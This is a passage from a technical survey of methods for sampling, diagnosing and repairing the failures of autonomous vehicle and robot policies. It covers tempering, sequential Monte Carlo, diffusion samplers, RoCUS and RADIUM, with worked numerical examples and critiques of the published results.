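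Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, prove conditions under which parallel tempering mixes quickly. Each chain must mix well inside every mode, the mildest chain must move easily between modes, and neighbouring targets must overlap enough for swaps to succeed. With one wall, for instance, chains at β = 0.2 and 0.4 accept about 48 per cent of proposed swaps, while those at 0 and 0.4 accept about 16 per cent.

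If the modes are unequal, these conditions are not enough. Woodard and colleagues also require that no mode's share be far smaller under the mild targets than under the final one. The two walls meet this condition, since the right side's share grows only from 60 to 90 per cent. But suppose the vehicle's software also has a fault that ends the run in failure whenever the first three pushes fall in one narrow range, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The distance to the walls gives no information about this fault. It causes 74 per cent of all failures but has a probability of only 0.01 per cent under the nominal model. Only the chain at β = 0 is likely to find it, after about 10,000 steps on average. Tempering still gives the right proportions in the long run, but for this mode it is no faster than rejection sampling.

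*Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (2026) analyses tempering without requiring the user to know the modes' locations or shapes. It assumes that the target has a well-behaved structure of several wells, which a tester can't check on a black-box simulator.

### Populations that are reweighted and resampled

Sequential Monte Carlo moves a whole population of runs from the nominal model to the failure distribution. For the two walls it would work like this:

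1. Draw, say, 1,000 sequences from the nominal model and simulate them.
2. Raise β a little and give each sequence the weight e^(−ΔβD), where Δβ is the increase.
3. Draw a new population from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to these weights.
4. Move each member by a few MCMC steps on the new target, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat from the second step until β is large enough.

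The left-hand share falls from 40 per cent to about 10 as β rises, because left-hand runs are further from their wall and lose weight faster. This change comes from the weights, so no member has to cross the middle. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* predicts for this reason that the method will generally beat MCMC when modes are well separated. *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions* (2022) proves error bounds that require only that the moves mix locally. Neural bridge sampling, the staged method of Sinha and colleagues, also raises β in this way.

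A population can lose a small mode by chance. If the final population held 20 independent members, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none was on the left. A mode missing from the first population is a worse problem, because the later steps only copy existing members and move them locally. A set of 1,000 initial draws misses the software fault about 90 per cent of the time, and the final population then contains only wall failures. If one draw hits the fault, the estimate of its frequency is ten times too high, and its share of failures is near 97 per cent instead of 74. Parallel tempering eventually corrects such errors because it keeps drawing from the nominal model, but a single pass of sequential Monte Carlo cannot correct them.

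### Exact proportions by dynamic programming

Small problems have an exact solution. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, start from the probability v(s) that a run now in state s will end in failure. It is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a safe final state. Everywhere else it is the average of v over the possible next states:

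$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,v(s'),$$

where s′ is the state that follows s under the disturbance x. Working backward from the end of the run gives v everywhere. The sampler then draws each disturbance from

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

In the product of these probabilities along a failing run, every v cancels except the first, which is the failure probability P(fail), and the last, which is 1. The run therefore has probability p(x)/P(fail), the same as in the failure distribution. The draws are independent and need no burn-in.

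In the two-wall example, the state is the number of pushes so far and their sum. After t pushes with sum y,

$$v = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-20}{\sqrt{25-t}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-22.5-y}{\sqrt{25-t}}\right),$$

where the two terms are the chances of ending beyond the right and left walls. The sampler's first push comes from a mixture with average 0.845 in 90.3 per cent of runs and −0.94 in the rest, so the proportions are right from the first step.

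The method requires a state that contains everything relevant to the future, including any memory the agent keeps, and a grid over all such states. Corso and colleagues tested a car turning left at a T-junction while other drivers occasionally brake, accelerate or signal misleadingly. Each car had 900 states, so two cars had 810,000 joint states and five cars had about 6 × 10¹⁴. For five cars, they solved the problem separately for the turning car paired with each of the other four, then combined the four solutions with a neural network. They also let only one driver deviate per time step, which cut the possible disturbances at each step from 2,401 to 28 but ruled out any collision that requires two drivers to deviate at once.

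With two cars, 16.7 per cent of the sampled runs ended in a collision, against 0.8 per cent under plain simulation. An exact v would make every run fail if a collision were possible from its starting position, so either the grid was too coarse or many starting positions were safe. The sampled collisions were also less likely than those from plain simulation, with a log-likelihood of −0.656 against −0.311, a gap of about ten standard errors. This could also be due to a coarse grid, or to the choice of starting positions, which an exact sampler must draw in proportion to their failure probability. This implementation is therefore not a reliable reference, even though the theorem is exact.

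The pendulum of Delecki and colleagues would be a better candidate because it has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and a controller without memory. A fine grid would show the true share of failures in each direction, which their Markov chains may have got wrong.

### Which checks reveal a missed mode

The usual check for agreement between chains is the Gelman-Rubin statistic, or R-hat. For long chains it is roughly √(1 + B/W), where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Values near 1 mean the chains agree, and users typically look for a value below 1.1 or, more strictly, 1.01.

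With five chains at each wall, R-hat is about 23 for the sum of the pushes. But it is 1.05 for the log-likelihood, which testers often monitor, because the push sequences that lead to left-wall and right-wall failures have almost the same norm. If all ten chains start on the right, R-hat is 1 for both quantities. The effective sample size doesn't help detect the problem, since it measures how quickly a chain moves around the mode it is in.

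| Check | Five chains at each wall | All ten chains at the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat of the sum | 23, clear warning | 1.0, passes |
| R-hat of the log-likelihood | 1.05, passes the looser limit | 1.0, passes |
| Effective sample size of each chain | passes | passes |
| 30 failures from rejection sampling | about 3 on the left instead of 15, clear warning | at least one on the left with probability 95% |
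| Dynamic programming | left share 9.7% instead of 50%, clear warning | left share 9.7% instead of 0, clear warning |

Checks that use only the chains therefore cannot detect a mode that every chain has missed. Rejection sampling can reveal it, but needs about 855,000 runs to produce 30 failures in this example. Even then, the 30 exact samples would miss a mode with 1 per cent of the failures about three times in four. Dynamic programming avoids this uncertainty if the grid is fine enough to contain the mode.

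### DiFS: a diffusion model of the failures

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, a method that trains a diffusion model to generate disturbance sequences. The network receives a target robustness for the run. Robustness measures how far the run stays from failure.

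Training begins with sequences from the nominal model. In each round the network generates 10,000 sequences for target robustness values spread evenly between the current threshold and failure, and the simulator computes their actual robustness. The threshold then moves to the median of the computed values (the 30 per cent quantile for one problem), and the network trains on all the accumulated sequences that are closer to failure than the previous threshold. Training stops when the threshold reaches failure. The method needs no gradients from the simulator.

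Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues compared DiFS with 1,000 exact failures for each of five problems. Collecting the exact failures took up to two billion plain simulations.

| Problem | Random inputs | Failure probability | Density | Coverage | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners of a plane | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 0.980 | 90% |
| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.872 | 0.901 | 80% |
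| Car at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.907 | 0.879 | 57% |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.653 | 0.876 | 67% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.886 | 0.981 | 69% |

Both scores use a ball around each exact failure that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour among the exact failures. Coverage is the fraction of balls that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of balls that contain each generated failure, divided by five, so it can exceed 1.

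DiFS used 100,000 simulations for the lander, in which plain simulation would find 0.06 failures on average. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a mixture of two normal densities to the worst runs, found no lander failures. Its coverage on the pendulum was 0.473 with almost no variation, about what a sampler would score if it found only one of two equally likely directions of fall. Adaptive stress testing had a lower coverage on the pendulum, 0.116.

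Coverage is worse at detecting an unlikely mode. With 1,000 samples of each kind, a perfect sampler scores about 0.97, since a ball is empty only when its centre's five nearest neighbours are all exact failures. In the two-wall example, a sampler that split its failures evenly would score about 0.90, and one that missed the left wall entirely would score about 0.88. Both would have a density near 1. DiFS scored between 0.876 and 0.901 on three of the five problems. Either small inaccuracies throughout the sample or a missing mode with a tenth of the failures could explain those scores. The paper also reports two different coverage scores for the two-corner problem, 0.980 in the main results and 0.839 in the appendix, with the same density and failure rate.

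The two corners are equally likely by symmetry, and the pendulum's two directions of fall probably are too. Since samples should split evenly in both cases, these tests can't show whether DiFS would reproduce an uneven ratio like 9.3.

DiFS has no acceptance step to correct the network's errors, so drawing more samples doesn't reduce the bias they cause. The nominal density affects the samples only through the first batch. Later rounds train partly on the network's own output, so errors can build up. As in sequential Monte Carlo, a mode missing from the first batch is hard to recover. With 10,000 initial draws, the first batch would contain no example of the software fault 37 per cent of the time.

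### DiffTilt: a search that stops at the first failure

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, published in July 2026, also uses a diffusion model, but trains it only once. The model learns the joint distribution of inputs and the resulting runs from 500 or 4,000 simulated examples. A second network, S, learns to predict how close a run is to failure. The method is meant to sample from the diffusion model's density multiplied by e^(βS). This is the exponential barrier with the diffusion model in place of the nominal model and S in place of the distance.

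At each step, the method generates several candidates, using the gradient of S to guide denoising. It simulates one of them, retrains S on the result, and stops as soon as a run violates the specification. The same diffusion model can work for many specifications of one system.

On six manoeuvres of a tractor with a trailer, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten attempts at each one, with an average of 20 to 56 simulations, excluding 4,000 training runs. The comparison method, FReaK, succeeded in all ten attempts at only two of the six. The specification said that the vehicle never reaches a parking position, so reaching one counted as a failure. With 500 training runs, DiffTilt never succeeded at two of the manoeuvres. On an automatic transmission, it never found a violation of three specifications that FReaK violated every time. Two of these concerned gear changes, where many different inputs give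 the same score and the gradient carries no information.

These are falsification results, and the paper reports no measure of how many modes the method finds. The method's samples wouldn't follow the failure distribution even if it continued after the first failure. The learned density may not match the real system, and raising β magnifies the density's errors in high-scoring regions. The steering is also approximate because it applies S to an estimate of the finished sample while the sample is still noisy. The simulator confirms that every returned failure is real, but how often a failure appears among the samples doesn't indicate how likely it is.

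Either method could supply starting points for MCMC chains. Running a few MCMC steps from each DiFS sample would correct the distribution of samples within each mode, but the diffusion model would still determine the share of samples in each mode unless the chains could also move between modes.

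## Diagnosis: what failure samples show about a policy

Once a sampler has collected failures, an engineer has to decide what to change in the agent. That decision depends on whether the engineer looks at the most severe failure, the most likely one, or a representative set, in which each kind of failure appears in proportion to how often it occurs in real operation.

### Severe, likely and representative failures

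In the example of the vehicle with walls at 20 on the right and −22.5 on the left, suppose that people work behind the left wall, so a collision there does more harm. A search for the most severe failure, with pushes limited to between −3 and 3, returns 25 pushes of −3. An engineer who sees this run would reinforce the left wall. But the run's density is less than 10⁻⁴⁵ times that of the most likely failure, so it will never happen in practice.

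A search for the most likely failure returns 25 pushes of 0.8 to the right. The engineer might then add an alarm that sounds after ten rightward pushes in a row. It would catch this run at the tenth step, but only about 40 per cent of real right-wall failures contain such a streak. The alarm would also sound in about one ordinary run in 120.

In a representative set of failures, 90.3 per cent of the runs hit the right wall. Each run includes some pushes in the other direction, and the runs that hit the same wall have only the large total of their pushes in common. This suggests an alarm on the running total. An alarm that sounded at 15 in either direction would catch practically every failure, usually several steps before it happened, and would sound in fewer than one ordinary run in 180.

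The most likely failure is useful because a single probable run is easy to study. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) points out that not all failures are equally likely, and therefore searches for the most probable path to a failure. The most severe failure is useful when an engineer needs to know the worst that could happen, but which failure is most severe depends on how severity is measured. Corso and colleagues consider a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The usual score for such a rule is the smaller of the two margins by which a pair breaks it. Aircraft 10 feet apart horizontally and 95 vertically score 5, while aircraft 400 and 50 feet apart score 50. The second pair counts as ten times as severe, although those aircraft are more than four times as far apart.

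### RoCUS: sampling situations that bring out a behaviour

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) argues for representative scenarios with the example of a self-driving car that swerves. A search for the worst case might find that the car swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. If the car will be used only in New York City, it would be more useful to learn that it swerves, less violently, when a pedestrian steps toward it at low speed.

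The method samples whole situations, called tasks, such as a layout of obstacles. In the terms used so far, the task is x and its assumed distribution is the nominal model p(x). A score b(x) measures some behaviour of the controller on that task, such as how jerkily it moves, and does not have to measure failure.

In the matching mode, the user names a target value b\* and the method samples from

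$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-(b(x)-b^*)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is the Gaussian weight of Delecki and colleagues, except that it penalises deviations on both sides of the target. The maximal mode is for when the user wants the score to be as high as possible. The method subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation, and maps the result b₀ to β = 1/(1 + e^(−b₀)), which lies between 0 and 1. It then uses the same weight with β in place of b and a target of 1.

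The user doesn't choose the width σ directly. Instead, the user chooses a fraction α, and the method sets σ so that

$$P\left(|b(x) - b^*| \le \sqrt{3}\,\sigma\right) = \alpha$$

under the nominal model. A uniform distribution with standard deviation σ extends √3σ to each side of its centre. If the weight were uniform, the method would amount to drawing ordinary tasks and keeping the fraction α whose scores fall in that window. With α = 0.1, the samples therefore stand for roughly the tenth of ordinary tasks that best match the target. The rule gives the same samples whether the score is in metres or centimetres, which avoids the dependence on units that affects Dawson and Fan's severity weight.

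In the 25-push example, with the sum as the score, the maximal mode and α set to the failure probability, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the window begins exactly at a sum of 20 and about 42 per cent of the draws fail. A failure far beyond the threshold gets up to 4.5 times the weight of one just past it. But the method has to estimate the distribution of scores from ordinary runs, and it would take about 3.2 million runs to see 100 sums above 20. The rule therefore suits behaviours that are fairly common, because for rare failures it requires an estimate that MCMC makes unnecessary.

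The sampler is a black-box Metropolis-Hastings chain. It starts from a random task and proposes a new one by adding normal noise, truncated to the allowed range. It then runs the controller on the new task and accepts or rejects that task. The acceptance probability includes the densities of the forward and reverse moves because truncation makes them unequal. If the controller is stochastic, the chain also changes the controller's random numbers. Zhou and colleagues ran each chain for 10,000 steps and discarded the first 5,000. A run took one to three hours on a consumer-grade computer.

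### What the samples revealed about four kinds of controller

In the navigation study, a robot crosses a square arena from the lower left corner to the upper right. Fifteen randomly placed points determine the obstacles. Zhou and colleagues compared three controllers:

- A random-tree planner grows a tree of random points until a branch reaches the target.
- A dynamical system heads straight for the target and bends its path around obstacles by a fixed formula.
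- A neural network imitates smoothed paths from the random-tree planner, using the robot's position and 16 distance readings.

The second study used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm starts above a table with a T-shaped divider and has to reach a random point under the divider, on its left or right side. The study compared the same two hand-designed methods with a network trained by reinforcement learning.

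The table gives the average score on ordinary tasks, followed by the average on the sampled tasks.

| Study | Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Neural network | Random tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Nearly straight path | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Navigation | Close to obstacles | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Navigation | Far from obstacles | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
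| Arm | Nearly straight path | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |

Sampling for nearly straight paths in the arena reduced the average deviation by about two thirds for the hand-designed controllers but only by a fifth for the neural network. The network seems to take detours even in the arenas that suit it best.

Zhou and colleagues also mapped where obstacles were more or less common in the sampled arenas than in ordinary ones. For the random tree, the sampled obstacles lay on either side of a clear diagonal corridor. The samples for the dynamical system showed the same corridor, with extra obstacles at its two ends. The system's formula keeps bending the path around an obstacle that the robot has already passed, and obstacles at the ends of the corridor happen to keep the path straight.

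The neural network mostly went left around the obstacles, and many restarted chains gave the same result. The network's design treats left and right alike, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself. They didn't retrain the network to test this. The network also drove close to obstacles, probably because the smoothed paths it imitates run close to them.

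The arm study sampled targets that the hand could reach with little movement. The random tree's samples were unevenly split between left and right, because the arm can reach some targets on the left in one straight motion of its joints, while every target on the right needs at least one intermediate position. The trained network handled both sides equally well.

The dynamical system had a badly chosen setting and reached the target in fewer than 15 per cent of runs, although it always succeeded when it moved the hand without the rest of the arm. Because failures were so common, the rare successes were more informative, so Zhou and colleagues sampled targets for which the hand ended closest to its goal. All these targets were on the left. The controller kept the hand 10 centimetres from the edges of the divider, half the length of the hand, but on the right the forearm or elbow could still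 catch. When they raised the clearance to 20 centimetres, the sampled successes appeared on both sides. They report a drastic improvement but give no new success rate.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which runs many random tasks and keeps those with the highest scores. With few tasks, the samples hardly showed the corridor. With many, they clustered near the extreme and no longer showed the obstacles at the ends. Zhou and colleagues also call this method very inefficient because it discards most of its runs. That matters less for common behaviours. If one task in ten shows the behaviour, 10,000 ordinary runs yield about 1,000 independent examples, whereas the states of a chain are correlated. The chain has a clear advantage only when the behaviour is rare.

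### Comparing failures with ordinary runs

Zhou and colleagues interpret their samples by comparing them with ordinary tasks, and the same approach works for failures. The engineer plots each disturbance's distribution among the failures next to its nominal distribution to look for differences. In the 25-push example, each push's average over 100 independent failures has a standard error of about 0.1, so a shift of 0.845 is easy to detect.

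The pattern of shifts shows when the agent is vulnerable. For the earlier vehicle that steers back by a tenth of its offset at each step, a wall at 9.15 makes failure exactly as rare as in the original example. Among the failures, the last push now averages 1.85 and the first only 0.15. An engineer would conclude that the vehicle recovers from early pushes but has no time to correct late ones.

Looking at one disturbance at a time can hide how they work together. In the original example, any two pushes have a correlation of about −0.04 given failure, because when one push is larger, the others don't have to be as large. Detecting this correlation in a single pair would take thousands of failures, but the correlations across all 300 pairs together reduce the variance of the sum from 25 to 1.2. It is therefore useful to find the direction in which failures vary least. In this example, that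 direction changes all the pushes equally, and it is the only one that affects whether the vehicle fails.

Averages are also misleading when an agent fails in several ways. With two walls, the average push is 0.67 across all failures, but 0.845 for right-wall failures and −0.94 for left-wall ones. The engineer should first group the failures, then compare each group with ordinary runs.

### Grouping and describing failures

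Grouping failures by their raw disturbances works only for short runs. With 25 pushes, two sequences that drive the agent into the same wall are about 6.9 apart on average, and two that drive it into different walls are about 11.3 apart. If 2,500 smaller pushes, rescaled to unit variance, produce the same two kinds of failure, the distances become 70.7 and 71.3, and random noise hides most of the difference. Grouping failures by what happened in the run, such as the agent's final position, avoids this problem.

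Recent studies of learned robot policies group failures to diagnose the policy. *DISEIL* (2026) does this for a policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a goal, forming the groups from the geometry of the scene alone and naming them afterwards. In one group, the block reaches the goal area almost upside down; in another, the arm never makes proper contact; in the third, the robot abandons the block partway. The number of groups depends on a statistic that compares distances within and between groups. *DISEIL* warns that this number varies from one round to the next and that three is not the true number of failure modes.

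*FailureSpot* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It describes robots that repeat a useless action, nearly stop moving, or keep making large movements without progress. Different models tend to fail in different ways, so the types of failure found for one model may not apply to another. *Failing Forward* (2026) classifies 150 randomly chosen failed runs of one such model. Most were failed grasps, and the rest were various rarer errors, such as picking the wrong object or letting go too early. These proportions would be a poor guide to how common each error is if the runs had come from a search for extreme cases instead.

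Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automate the whole process. A model that takes images and text as input writes a likely cause for each failure, and a language model sorts these explanations into named groups and counts them. They tested it on robot kitchen tasks for which experts had written down the causes of failure. According to an AI judge, the explanations agreed with the experts in 76 per cent of the simulated cases and 57 per cent of the real ones. A standard text-clustering method produced groups with names like "Robot task failures", which don't suggest any repair.

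The failures in these studies come from recorded runs, but the same grouping would work on samples from a Markov chain. The group sizes would then be only as reliable as the chain's sampling. For example, grouping samples from the pendulum chains that probably drew too many falls in one direction would overstate how common those falls are.

*Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) also describes groups of failures with formulas, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" or "eventually" about quantities that change over time. A formula should be checked for how often the runs that satisfy it fail and how many of the failures it covers. In the 25-push example, "every push is at least 0.8" guarantees failure, but it is true of fewer than one failing run in a trillion. "The pushes average at least 0.8" is true of every failing run and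 no others.

### Why a shift is not a cause

A disturbance that differs between failures and ordinary runs did not necessarily cause the failures. Suppose the nominal model also includes a temperature for each step, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the push but no effect on the vehicle. The average temperature among the failures would still shift by 0.68 standard deviations, almost as much as the average push.

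Even when a disturbance affects the outcome, blaming it can be arbitrary. In the 25-push example, setting any one push to zero prevents about 45 per cent of the failures. So in an average failing run, setting any one of about 11 pushes to zero would have prevented the failure. Yet the vehicle fails because it never corrects its course, and the nominal pushes would be harmless if it did. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues could see from the arm samples that all the successes were on the left, but they needed their knowledge of the arm's joints to explain why.

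Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning the simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea inside the policy. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues train a second network to break the policy's internal activity into separate features, and name each feature after a fact that is almost always true when the feature is active, such as "the gripper will close next". They then force a feature to stay active. For 12 of 14 movement features in one policy, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent.

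These tests show that the policy uses the features to choose its actions. The diagnosis of a particular failure is less well supported, because it comes from a statistical model trained to tell successful runs from failed ones. Confirming it would require changing the feature in that run and seeing whether the robot succeeds.

### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

Samples contain only failures that the simulator can produce. The navigation robot in RoCUS slides without friction along any obstacle it hits, so no sample can show it jammed against a wall by friction. Samples can also miss failure modes that the simulator can produce but the chain never reached, though longer runs or better moves may find these.

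The samples also represent only the tasks the nominal model describes. If the company with the New York car later sells it in farming areas, farm animals become likely, and the engineers have to sample again with a new p(x).

These limits matter more as testers replace hand-written simulators with world models, neural networks that learn to predict what happens next. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether such models reproduce how robot policies fail. It separates planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from failures to carry out a sensible plan, and compares how often each occurs in the world model and in reference runs. It also checks whether policies go from success to failure under the same conditions in both. The overall failure rate is not enough for diagnosis, because it can match when the causes differ. If a policy fails in 40 per cent of real runs because it picks the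 wrong object, and in 40 per cent of simulated runs because it drops the right one, an engineer who relied on the simulated runs would try to improve the policy's grip instead of its choice of object.

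## Repair: changing a policy against its sampled failures

Once engineers have sampled a policy's failures, they can train the policy on them. This can backfire if they sample only once and train until those failures disappear, because every change to the policy also changes which disturbance sequences make it fail.

### Why a fixed set of failures goes out of date

The vehicle with walls at 20 and −22.5 fails with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the engineer can change only a constant steering correction, which moves the vehicle's final position c units to the left. The cost is 20 at either wall and one unit lower for each unit of distance from the nearer wall. The engineer draws a perfect sample of failures, 90.3 per cent of them on the right. The training loss is roughly the average amount by which the cost exceeds 20.

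The loss on this sample is lowest at about c = 4, which prevents 88 per cent of the sampled failures. But a sum of −18.5 is now enough to hit the left wall, so the true failure probability rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, three times what it was before the repair. The sample contains none of these new failures, because runs with sums between −22.5 and −18.5 were safe under the original policy.

Sampling again does not solve the problem if the engineer keeps making full repairs. In a fresh sample from the corrected vehicle, nearly all the failures are on the left. Minimising the loss on that sample moves c to about −3.4 and raises the failure probability to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer instead makes small corrections, each against a fresh sample, c settles at 1.25, where the vehicle is equally likely to hit either wall. The failure probability there is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, the lowest any constant correction can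 achieve.

Dawson and Fan designed their repair method around this problem. In the later RADIUM paper, Dawson and colleagues add that old failures can cause overconfidence, because a policy may handle every failure case found so far and still be vulnerable to others.

### The repair distribution

Both papers treat repair as a sampling problem too. RADIUM samples the policy's parameters θ from

$$p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto p_0(\theta)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[J(\theta,x_i)-J^*]_+\right).$$

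Here x₁ to xₙ are the sampled failures, J(θ, x) is the cost of running policy θ on disturbance sequence x, and J\* is the failure threshold. The bracketed term is the same exponential linear unit as in RADIUM's failure weight, with the sign of its argument reversed. The prior p₀ describes which policies the engineer considers reasonable before seeing the failures. Dawson and Fan's earlier version has no threshold and uses the average cost J directly in the exponent.

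If the prior is a normal distribution around the old policy θ₀, with standard deviation s for each parameter, the negative logarithm of the repair distribution is

$$\frac{|\theta-\theta_0|^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[J(\theta,x_i)-J^*]_+ + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is a regulariser, which penalises moving far from the old policy, and the second is an ordinary training loss on the sampled failures. Finding the most probable policy is therefore regularised training. A strong regulariser protects against stale samples. In the example, s = 1 gives c = 0.7 instead of 4, and the failure probability falls by about a third instead of tripling. But Dawson and Fan use uniform priors for four of their five tasks, where only the allowed parameter range limits how far the policy can move.

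A policy drawn from this distribution may be far from its peak. The bracket is never below −1, so a policy that handles all the failures can gain a factor of at most e⁶, about 400, over one that exceeds the threshold by 5 on average. Suppose only one random change to the network in a million repairs the failures. An exact sampler would then return a repaired policy at most about 0.04 per cent of the time. Repairs could plausibly be that rare in the larger networks that Dawson and colleagues repair, which have tens of thousands of parameters. Their chains find good policies because they take a limited number of steps, many along the gradient, and because the algorithm keeps the best result. The repair half of the method is closer to training with added noise than to sampling. Dawson and colleagues report that the noise helps because it keeps the policy from settling into a narrow solution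 that suits only quirks of the simulator.

### Two populations that take turns

The algorithm keeps one population of policies and another of failures, usually five or ten of each. RADIUM proceeds as follows:

1. Draw both populations from their priors. For the tasks with cameras, start from a policy that has already learned the task.
2. At round i of N, set the tempering factor τ = 1 − e^(−5i/N), which multiplies the exponents of both targets.
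3. Move each policy by a short Markov chain on the repair distribution for the current failures.
4. Move each failure by a short chain on the softened failure target for the new policies.
5. Repeat from the second step. In the last rounds, replace the chains with plain gradient descent, a change that the papers call quenching.
6. Return the policy with the highest density under the repair distribution, together with the final failures.

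With 50 rounds, τ starts at 0.1, passes 0.5 in the seventh round and ends at 0.99, so the targets sharpen gradually, as in sequential Monte Carlo. Dawson and Fan include tempering as an option but found that none of their problems needed it.

Dawson and Fan's pseudocode scores a disturbance sequence by the lowest cost it causes for any policy in the population, so a sequence scores highly only if it makes every policy fail. RADIUM instead averages the logarithm of the failure weight over the population, which gives a smoother target. If one policy hits only the right wall and another only the left, no sequence makes both fail, so none scores highly under the first rule. RADIUM's average still gives a higher score to a sequence that makes either policy fail.

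Dawson and Fan used short chains, with 100 rounds of ten steps for the search and power-grid tasks and 50 rounds of five steps for the drones. That is far too few steps to sample the failure distribution accurately in a simulator where failures are rare, but repair requires only a small improvement in each round. The small populations are a greater concern. Ten independent failures from the two-wall example would include none at the left wall 36 per cent of the time, and in that case a policy update based on them would push the vehicle further left.

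RADIUM also quenches for much of the run, 20 or 25 of the 50 rounds on the tasks without cameras. During those rounds it resembles adversarial gradient descent, a competing method, except that it starts from a more varied set of failures.

### The theorem on repaired policies

Dawson and colleagues also give a formula for the policies that this alternation should produce in the long run. To derive it, they assume a population of one policy and one failure, and replace the exponential linear unit with the simpler max(0, z). They also assume that both chains converge in every round. According to the theorem, policies follow the density

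$$f(\theta) = p_0(\theta)\,\frac{E\left[\min(1,\,e^{J(\theta,x)-J^*})\right]}{E\left[e^{J(\theta,x)-J^*}\right]},$$

where both averages are over the nominal model. The fraction is 1 if the policy never fails and falls as failures become more frequent or more severe. The formula thus predicts that the algorithm favours policies that avoid failure.

The proof treats the alternation as a Gibbs sampler, a Markov chain that redraws one variable at a time given the others. This requires the failure distribution and the repair distribution to be conditional distributions of a single joint density of θ and x. They generally aren't, because the first assigns more probability to failures with high cost and the second to policies with low cost. Dividing one conditional density by the other shows that a joint density exists only if the cost is a sum of one term for the policy and another for the disturbances,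 so that changing the policy changes the cost of every run by the same amount. The steering correction violates this condition because it lowers the cost near one wall and raises it near the other. The proof also drops the normalising constant of the repair distribution, which varies with x.

For example, suppose two policies are equally likely under the prior. One never fails, and the other fails only in a situation that occurs once in a thousand runs, where it exceeds the threshold by 5. Every safe run of either policy stays 20 below the threshold. The formula gives the failing policy a probability of 0.7 per cent, but working out the alternation directly gives 33 per cent.

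The difference arises because the procedure doesn't keep the failures it found earlier. While the safe policy is in use, there are no failures to find, so the sampler nearly always draws an ordinary situation. Both policies handle that situation equally well, so the next policy drawn is the failing one half the time. The sampler then finds the failure again, and the cycle repeats.

Even where the formula applies, it does not measure safety. If the failing policy's safe runs stayed only 2 below the threshold instead of 20, its failures would be just as common and severe, but the fraction in the formula would rise from 0.007 to 0.48. So the formula gives more weight to a policy with a thinner margin in its safe runs. The support for RADIUM therefore comes from its experiments, where populations of several members and short chains let the algorithm retain more information than the theorem's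 version would.

### Repairs in simulation

The two papers cover tasks that range from planned flight paths to large neural networks:

| Task | Adjustable parameters | Disturbance inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 6 robots against 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Search, 12 robots against 20 | 120 | 200 |
| Formation of 5 drones | 30 | 1,280 |
| Formation of 10 drones | 100 | 1,280 |
| Power grid, 14 nodes | 32 | 20 |
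| Power grid, 57 nodes | 98 | 80 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | about 1,800 | 5 |
| Arm pushing a bottle | about 1,200 | 7 |
| Car on a highway, with camera | 64,000 | 20 |
| Car at an intersection, with camera | 64,000 | 30 |
| Drone among obstacles, with camera | 84,000 | 12 |
| Grasping from a depth image | 266,000 | 4 |

Dawson and Fan compared their method with domain randomisation, which trains a design on random draws from the nominal model, and with adversarial gradient descent, which alternates between improving the designs and making a population of failures worse, without any random noise. They then ran each final design on 100,000 random disturbances and checked whether the predicted failures were as bad as the worst cases in this test.

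For the drones and the power grid, domain randomisation and adversarial descent made the final design look more reliable than it was. The design handled all the failures they predicted, but a long tail of test runs still performed poorly. In the search task, domain randomisation missed the worst cases and adversarial descent found some of them. Only the sampling methods, with or without gradients, accurately predicted worst-case performance on all three tasks.

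The designs improved less uniformly. Sampling produced much better drone formations than adversarial descent or domain randomisation did. On the power grid, its designs cost more in good conditions but had far fewer very expensive outcomes. On the search task, it did slightly better than adversarial descent but no better than domain randomisation.

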